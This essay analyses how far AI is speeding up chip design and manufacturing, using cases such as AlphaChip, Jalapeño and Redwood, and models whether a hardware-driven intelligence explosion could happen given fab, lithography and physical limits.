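Making a chip involves seven stages. Engineers first choose an architecture, meaning the chip's main parts and how data moves between them. They write logic code that specifies what each part does, run tests to verify the code, and turn it into a physical layout with a position for every component and wire. They then send the finished layout to a factory, which is called tape-out. The factory fabricates the chip using a manufacturing process that takes years to develop. Finally, packaging connects the chip to memory and to a circuit board.

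### Three kinds of gain

AI could shorten the design cycle, so the same chip arrives sooner. It could improve the design, so a chip made with the same manufacturing process does more computation. Or it could improve the manufacturing process, so factories can print smaller transistors.

Only a better manufacturing process continues Moore's Law in the strict sense, because it keeps raising the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Clever design can also raise that number by wasting less space, but Moore thought in 1975 that chip designers had already made most of that gain.

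Speeding up design also has a limited effect on the full chip cycle. Suppose a new chip takes 30 months from the first plans to working machines, and design accounts for 12 of them. If AI cuts design time by 90%, to 1.2 months, the whole cycle still takes 19.2 months. That is only 36% shorter, because the other 18 months stay the same. Doubling the AI's speed after that would save just 18 more days, so a loop that shortens only the design stage soon stops speeding up.

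If each generation of chips doubled computing speed, chips would become 16 times faster in ten years with 30-month cycles and 76 times faster with 19.2-month cycles. The 76-fold gain would require a better manufacturing process every 19.2 months. If new processes still arrived every 30 months, a company could try more designs on each one, but it would gain only the speed that the better designs added.

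### Architecture, logic code and verification

Several of the best-documented results come from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models build new proposals from the best ones. The method works only where a program can measure how good an answer is, which is true of much of chip design.

At the architecture stage, researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve to build ArchAgent, which designs rules for what a chip should discard when its cache, a small, fast memory, fills up. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, ArchAgent took two days to find a rule that beat the previous best by 5.3% on a set of Google workloads. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, it took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement. We'd expect this smaller, slower gain if improvements get harder to find, though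 the two tests also differ in other ways.

Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said there was "still a lot of human guidance". People came up with the ideas and directed the model, which worked out the details. They also decided that the cache was worth improving.

Logic code is a more natural task for language models, since engineers write it in languages such as Verilog. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. VentureBeat reports that Google's engineers checked that the new circuit still gave correct results and added it to an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Neither announcement gives a figure for how much faster or smaller the chip became.

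The 2025 announcement also reports speedups for kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip. AlphaEvolve made one kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. Halving the total would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. These gains are useful, but they count as software progress because the chips stay the same.

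Other systems generate whole processors. In March 2026 the company Verkor described an agent that had designed a working processor core, and TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026) reports that the design took 12 hours. The agent used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so its layout wasn't ready for a factory. A second version of the system took 80 hours to design a chip for running language models, according to a title in the reference list of *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware design.

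It is hard to tell how well such methods would work on the large chips in data centres. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (November 2026) found that researchers had rarely evaluated the methods on AI chips and had hardly tested whether they transfer to the memory systems of real training hardware. It also cites a controlled study in which agents working in loosely organised loops could do worse than a model that wrote the code once from a careful prompt.

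Verification takes a lot of effort because a mistake that survives until fabrication can delay a chip by months. AI agents can run a simulation, read the report, change the code and try again. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that some of the biggest benefits come from mundane work, such as turning a specification in ordinary language into a formal description that software can check. People still have to decide what the chip should do, and even perfect verification won't catch a mistake in that decision, because it only checks the design against the specification.

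### AlphaChip and its critics

The longest-running dispute about AI in chip design concerns physical layout. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human engineers months.

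AlphaChip treats layout as a game. It starts with an empty grid, places one block at a time, and receives a score at the end. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that measuring a layout's true quality can take many hours, so the score combines quick estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Google first trains the system on blocks from earlier chips, which is meant to help it lay out new ones faster and better.

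Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. AlphaChip's v5e layouts had wires 3.2% shorter than those by human experts, according to The Decoder. But Google used the system for a limited set of blocks, and people still did most of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*.

Outside researchers tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and questioned its performance. Markov argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google had withheld critical steps of the method and most of the data needed to check it.

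Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the outside researchers hadn't run the same method, because they had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on outdated technology. Goldie and her colleagues also pointed out that *Nature*, which published the original paper, had investigated the complaints and upheld the work, and that Markov had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

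The critics then repeated their tests to meet these objections. In a revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), they started from the trained model that Google released in 2024. They used ten times as much experience collection as before, twice the recommended amount of training and some 7-nanometre designs. Their main comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies.

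Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps, got the best score in six of the nine cases. It produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial tool from Cadence had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than 3.

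Cheng and colleagues also found a problem with the score AlphaChip optimizes. Among 30 good layouts of one design, the score's rank correlation with wire length was 0.40, where 1 would mean both put the layouts in the same order. Its rank correlation with the total delay beyond the timing limits was only 0.09. So once a layout is fairly good, improving its score may do little to make the chip faster.

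This is strong evidence that AlphaChip isn't generally better than older software, but weaker evidence about how it performs on TPUs, because the public test designs are not TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test inside Google in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. But the tools' licences prevented them from publishing the comparison, and by November 2025 Google still hadn't released all the data and code needed to reproduce the original results.

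The outcome of the dispute matters less for an intelligence explosion than for Google's reputation. Even by Google's figures, the v5e gain was a few per cent on part of one stage of chip design. If simulated annealing works as well, software had automated much of this work long before modern AI, during the decades when Moore's Law held steady.

### Tools for the rest of the industry

Most chip companies buy their design software from a few suppliers. Synopsys sells DSO.ai, which tries many layouts for an existing design and learns from earlier attempts. The company reports more than 100 chips taped out (sent for manufacture) with it, productivity gains of more than threefold and power savings of up to 25%. These are the seller's own figures, and the 25% is a best case. Cadence sells similar tools, and by 2024 the two companies together claimed hundreds of designs completed with them.

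With these tools, engineers still set the goals and decide what to try next. The newest products automate more of this work. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models. Synopsys announced the platform in September 2026 and plans to make it generally available by the end of the year, so it has no track record yet.

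### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, its first AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* calls it probably the strongest example so far of AI helping to design a chip that has been made. OpenAI (2026) said the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for this kind of chip. It also said its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process".

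It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI, because there is no similar project without AI to compare it with. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and the experience of its partner Broadcom, which turned the design into silicon. The starting date is also uncertain. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, about 30 months before the end of 2026, when OpenAI plans to have deployed the first chips. By that dating, the nine months would cover less than a third of the project.

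OpenAI gave more detail at Hot Chips, an industry conference, in August. According to Tom's Hardware, AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits beat the human versions by 56%, 21% and 10%. AI also made the matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller. If those units covered 40% of the chip's surface, for example, this would free only 4% of the surface.

Jalapeño seems to be a very good chip overall. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it outperformed Nvidia's chips on several open models in OpenAI's benchmarks. Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited to test it in its laboratory, also rated it above Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But people designed the architecture, and much of the advantage probably comes from building a chip for one purpose. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes it on an existing 3-nanometre process,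 so any contribution from AI is a better or faster design and doesn't continue Moore's Law.

Jalapeño is also designed to run models, not to train them. It could let OpenAI run more AI researchers for the same money, but it would help less with the training experiments those researchers need.

### Architect Labs' Redwood

In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs said its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification, and the system produced all the logic code, the tests, and the software that runs on the chip. Architect Labs called this the first time AI had autonomously designed a "production-worthy" AI chip. Verkor had reported its own design for a language-model chip in May, so whether Redwood was first depends on what "production-worthy" means.

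Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire and which engineers often use to test designs. It has not been manufactured as a chip of its own. On the FPGA, it is slower than Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the product it is said to beat. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Redwood produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of words) per second when running a small language model, while the Jetson produced 28.

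The company's headline figure, 1.75 times the Jetson's speed, is based on a projected 49 tokens per second for a version made on an 8-nanometre process. The FPGA ran at 250 megahertz and the Jetson at 1,020, so Redwood did about 1.8 times as much per clock cycle. The company is therefore in effect assuming that a manufactured Redwood could run at about the Jetson's clock speed without losing efficiency. That is possible, but physical layout often reveals problems with timing and power, and Architect Labs had not yet completed that stage. Its claim of 3.4 times the Jetson's performance per watt also depends on a calculated power figure.

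The verification results are promising but incomplete. Architect Labs says that its tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions, and that the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised, not whether they caught every error in it. No outside group appears to have checked the results, which come from a company that had raised $24 million in June to sell AI-designed chips (Reuters, *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip*, 2026).

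Architect Labs also used a language model running on Redwood to look for improvements to the operations it was running, and the model found several. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, and in a narrow sense it is, because the model improved how its own hardware was used. iXBT points out that the term usually means much more than this. The model tuned a few operations but did not design a better successor to itself or to the system that designed the chip.

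If Redwood works in silicon, it will be good evidence that AI can shorten the middle of the design cycle from months to weeks for a fairly small chip. A data-centre chip is far larger and would be a harder test.

### The manufacturing process, fabrication and packaging

AI has the fewest demonstrated gains in improving the manufacturing process, where a gain would continue Moore's Law. Google DeepMind's 2026 update mentions one example, in which the chipmaker Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its computational lithography software several times faster. This software calculates how a pattern will print on silicon, so engineers can now simulate larger areas and rule out bad ideas sooner. But they still have to print and measure real wafers before they have a better process.

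Google, OpenAI and Architect Labs don't claim that AI sped up fabrication or packaging. A factory takes as long to fabricate an AI-designed chip as a human-designed one. Fabrication and packaging account for part of the 18 months that stayed fixed in the earlier example, and they help set the minimum generation time of the hardware loop.

### Closed and open links

We can call a link in the loop closed if AI's work ends up in hardware that runs later AI models. By that standard, some links in chip design are closed, but only for small improvements, and people approve each one.

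| Stage | What AI does in 2026 | What people still do | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | refines single parts, such as cache rules | choose the overall design and its purpose | mostly open |
| Logic code | improves circuits, writes small chips | write the specification, review the code | closed for some circuits |
| Verification | writes tests, finds and fixes errors | define correct behaviour, approve the result | partly closed |
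| Physical layout | places some blocks, tunes settings | set the limits, do most of the work on large chips | closed for some blocks |
| Manufacturing process | speeds up simulations | develop the process and run the experiments | open |
| Fabrication | no reported speed-up in these cases | run the factories | open |
| Packaging | no reported speed-up in these cases | develop and carry it out | open |

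This matters for the hardware *r* of about 5 because that estimate relies on transistor counts, which grew largely through better manufacturing processes. We therefore can't infer from it how quickly AI could improve designs while the process stays the same.

Suppose AI did all chip design but people kept developing new manufacturing processes at their old pace. With a software *r* of 0.7, those new processes alone would support only steady exponential growth. Runaway growth would require an *r* above 0.3 from design alone, and would last only as long as designers could keep finding better ways to use the same transistors.

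## What a continuing Moore's Law depends on

An intelligence explosion driven by hardware needs better manufacturing processes as well as better chip designs, and the AIs that do the next round of research have to run on the new chips.

The table lists five assumptions behind such a runaway. Some matter only for the finite date at which the equations reach infinity. If others fail, growth stops accelerating or accelerates for a shorter time.

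| Assumption | Current figure | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving at the recent rate | computation per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, transistor density about every four | growth that relies on outside chip progress slows in proportion |
| Research pays off as it did in the past | hardware *r* of about 5 up to 2014, perhaps half that now | the acceleration, if the combined *r* falls below 1 |
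| Money and factories keep up | two to four years to build a factory, shortages until at least 2028 | the acceleration, once factories set the pace |
| Physics leaves room | perhaps ten doublings of energy efficiency, very uncertain | the finite date, and how long the acceleration lasts |
| New chips reach the AI quickly | about 30 months from first design to deployment for one recent chip | the finite date, and the acceleration too if the delay stays long |

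### Density, price and power

Moore's Law in the strict sense has slowed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and the next generation, Rubin, roughly 180 million. Blackwell sales began in late 2024, and as of October 2026 Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin, according to Epoch AI. A 38% gain in about two years means one doubling in about four years, half the traditional pace. This compares just two manufacturing processes, so it is only a rough guide to the trend.

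Companies partly make up for this by joining more silicon in one package. United Daily News' *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, already produces packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC plans packages 14 times that area for 2028. Larger packages hold more transistors and let them exchange data faster, but they also use more silicon, so much of the gain is like the gain from buying more chips.

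Computation per dollar has improved faster than density. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The longer record is probably a safer guide, because the recent one covers only three years and one major change of chip generation.

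Chip prices also depend on profit margins and shortages. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, computation per dollar would rise without any technical progress. Shortages lower computation per dollar by raising prices. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

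The performance figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, which can differ a lot from speeds in use. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Peak speed may therefore understate recent progress for a loop that depends on running many AI researchers.

Part of the past gain in performance per chip came from using less precise arithmetic, and that source has nearly run out. Performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, but only 36% a year when Epoch AI measures every chip on 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, that difference compounds to about a factor of five. Lower precision could explain most of it, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI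 sees little or no room to go further. The 49% figure for performance per dollar adjusts for precision, so it doesn't include this gain.

Computation per watt improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which implies a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. Data centre records roughly support the 40% figure. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Efficiency would have to double every 23 months to account for the difference.

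### Better chips and more spending

Most of the growth in AI computing comes from higher spending. The computing power that companies use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar therefore rose by only about 43% a year, and higher spending accounted for nearly four fifths of the doublings in computing power.

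Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each year comes from both higher spending and better chips, and the balance changes from year to year. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips tripled from about $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, while performance per dollar rose by 23%, so higher spending accounted for most of the growth. In 2025, spending rose by 63%, to $196 billion, and performance per dollar rose by 91%, so better chips accounted for slightly more than half.

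Growth in the computing power of Google's TPU shipments also came from both more chips and better ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% and their total computing power doubled, so each chip was only about 21% more powerful on average.

The distinction matters because models that hold the number of chips fixed count only improvements in the chips. If outside progress doubles chip speed every 2.5 years and software has an *r* of 0.7, AI labour eventually doubles every nine months. If chip speed doubles only every four years, as transistor density does, this growth slows but continues, with AI labour eventually doubling every 14 months.

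### Whether past returns to research will continue

When AI does the chip research, the past trend in chip speed matters less than how much improvement each unit of research brings. The hardware *r* of about 5 comes from comparing transistor counts with research effort from 1971 to 2014, when effort doubled about every ten years. If effort has kept growing at that rate and density now doubles every four years, *r* has fallen to about 2.6. If effort instead now doubles every five years, *r* is only 1.25. Using computation per dollar would give a higher *r*, but that measure also reflects better architecture and lower profit margins.

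*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chip companies also needed more capital as they hired more researchers. The research budgets behind the estimate of *r* include some equipment, but not the factories where engineers turn a laboratory process into a working one. An AI that replaced the engineers would still need those factories.

Two corrections together could push the hardware *r* below 1. If it is now 2.6 and human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to research, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed, AI labour contributes about 1.6. If half of that should be credited to factories outside the research budget, AI labour contributes only 0.8. A hardware loop with an *r* of 0.8 would slow down on its own, but it would still speed up if combined with a software *r* above 0.2.

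So this assumption could be very wrong without preventing a runaway, as long as AI labour can partly replace capital. If it can't, a lack of equipment soon limits chip research, and both the acceleration and the finite date disappear.

### Money, factories and lithography

CNAS estimates that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC runs one in Arizona and plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment, which suggests that each fab costs roughly $30 billion. Customers have booked all the capacity of the fourth Arizona fab, although TSMC had not broken ground on it by May 2026.

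TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its chief executive said in October that it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). A year earlier, he had said its advanced capacity was "not enough".

These fabs need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML doesn't expect its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028 and is now looking for ways to add more, according to International Business Times'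 *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

In 2023 the tightest constraint was advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory. In 2024 and 2025 it was most often electricity, and by 2026 it was the chips themselves, especially processors and memory. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall in TSMC's packaging capacity would narrow from about 20% to 10% during the year. Electricity could become the main constraint again, because the power needed per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly the same, so power demand rises with spending.

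Until recently, AI companies could get more processors by outbidding makers of phones and computers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced processor production, but over 90% of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Taking all of the advanced processor production would multiply their supply by about eight, but only once. In practice, contracts prevent much of this shift, and AI chips are concentrated on the newest production lines, which are already full.

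Memory may be harder to improve. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips to supply data to a processor quickly. A gigabyte of it uses three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and memory density has hardly improved for a decade. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processors stayed at 13% to 14%. An AI that halved the cost of processors would cut total component spending by only about 7%. Faster processors wouldn't help much either if memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

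Companies also have to be able and willing to pay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they need loans, new investors or rapidly growing revenue. Chipmakers hesitate to invest because a fab that opens after a boom can lose billions. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the success of ChatGPT, and this contributed to the 2026 shortage.

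Better designs can avoid some of these constraints by using existing production lines. In March 2026 Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from its older H200 to Rubin, so the same supplier could provide more computing power without waiting for a new fab. But a new manufacturing process needs new or converted equipment. If no improvement in AI can make that equipment arrive faster, the pace of factory construction eventually limits growth, which stops accelerating.

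### How much room physics leaves

A transistor is a switch, and a very small one leaks current even when it is off. TSMC's newest process, which entered mass production in late 2025, reduces this leakage by wrapping the gate that controls the current around the channel that carries it. TSMC's next major change moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. Such changes allow further gains, but chipmakers can make each only once.

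*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay sceptical of a sudden explosion, argues that conventional chips are already approaching the point where any improvement in one respect makes them worse in another. It doesn't estimate how many doublings remain, but energy use gives a rough idea.

According to the Landauer limit, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An AI chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 350 million times as much. That would leave room for 28 doublings in energy efficiency if each operation erased only one bit. But multiplying two numbers erases many bits, and a reliable switch needs more than the minimum energy. If each operation erased 10,000 bits at 50 times the minimum energy, about nine doublings would remain. Both numbers are guesses, and a tenfold error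 in either changes the answer by more than three doublings.

The essay estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ chip operations per second. By that estimate, the brain is a thousand times as efficient as the chip in the example, so chips would need ten doublings to match it. If one synaptic operation is equivalent to only one chip operation, they would need just over three.

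Yudkowsky thinks there is much more room for improvement, because he estimates that the brain is half a million times, or 19 doublings, less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. The essay replies that only reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could come close to that limit. They would probably have to be larger, slower or less reliable. This is a good reason not to count on all 19 doublings, but it doesn't rule out computers more efficient than the brain.

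Ten doublings is therefore a reasonable figure for an example, though not a forecast. At the current rate of 40% a year, they would take about 20 years without help from AI. A physical limit rules out infinite growth from hardware alone, but growth can still accelerate before reaching it, unless further improvements become so difficult that the combined *r* falls below 1 early on.

### From design to installed machines

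OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken about 30 months from the start of design to first deployment, if OpenAI meets its schedule. New manufacturing processes take longer. TSMC began mass production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and expects its successor, A14, to follow in 2028. ASML already sells its next generation of lithography machines, High-NA, but TSMC plans to use them from 2030, when its chief executive said the technology would be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

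The later steps are shorter. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip usually goes on sale weeks or months after factories make its main parts. A new one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but a company can avoid that wait if the new chips fit into an existing data centre.

Buyers switch to new chips quickly. In Epoch's data, Blackwell accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. But older chips stay in use for years. For leading chips, the median time between release and the last frontier model that a company trained on them was 3.9 years.

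The installed stock of chips is young mainly because it grows so fast. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, about 60% of the total is less than a year old. If spending stayed constant and performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, that share would fall to a third. A shortage of money or factories would therefore also delay the benefits of better chips.

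Any minimum delay prevents growth from becoming infinite by a finite date, as in the earlier example of six-month rounds. A long minimum delay also stops the acceleration.

### Whether AI could shorten the physical steps

There is a fairly good case that AI could shorten these delays, because many of them have little to do with physics. TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in October 2026 and plans mass production there in the first half of 2028, at most 21 months later. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. AI could find more such improvements. It could also forecast demand better, which might persuade cautious companies to build fabs before a shortage starts.

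AI could also replace some physical tests with simulations. Suppose a new process needs ten successive rounds of test wafers, and each round takes two months. If better simulations cut that to five rounds, the work takes 10 months instead of 20. Engineers could also run tests in parallel if none depends on another's result.

But even an AI that thinks infinitely fast needs at least one round of testing, which takes two months in this example. Simulations are also least reliable for new materials and new kinds of transistor, because engineers have little data to check them against. A fab also needs clean rooms, lithography machines, memory and power, and its output grows only as fast as the slowest-growing of these. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but they would have to be built first.

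AI will probably shorten the physical steps a lot, but not to days. Growth is therefore very unlikely to become infinite at a finite date, but it could still accelerate for several years. That acceleration depends mostly on whether the shortest possible round is closer to six months or two years.

### A rise of ten doublings

Suppose AI takes over chip research and doubles the speed of chips ten times, making them 1,024 times faster. As in the historical record, the first doubling takes two years, and each of the next four needs 14% more research than the one before. Each of the last five needs three times as much research as the one before, because chips are approaching their limits. The AIs run on the new chips, but their software doesn't improve. The table shows the total time for different minimum lengths of a round.

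| Doublings | Chip speed | No minimum | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | 4.1 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 32 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 6.1 years | 10 years |
| 7 | 128 | 5.2 years | 5.8 years | 8.1 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.6 years | 9.2 years | 11.9 years | 20 years |

With a six-month minimum, growth accelerates for about four years, stays fast for another two and then slows down, without anything becoming infinite. Chips become about a thousand times faster in 9.2 years, compared with 24 times faster at one doubling every two years.

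If a company's chips could run 10,000 AI researchers at the start, the same number of chips could run 10 million at the end. They would need no more electricity if the whole gain came from energy efficiency.

Software progress could make the rise much larger. With a software *r* of 0.5, each doubling of chip speed eventually supports one doubling of software efficiency, so AI labour would grow about a millionfold. This assumes software has as much room to improve as chips do. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* cites video games as a reason to doubt that. Game programmers soon got nearly everything they could out of each new generation of hardware, then had to wait for the next.

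The result also depends heavily on how many doublings are left. If only three remain, as in the lower brain-based estimate, chips become eight times faster and then stop improving. With a software *r* of 0.5, AI labour would still grow about 64-fold, but most of the acceleration from hardware would end before the minimum length of a round mattered much.
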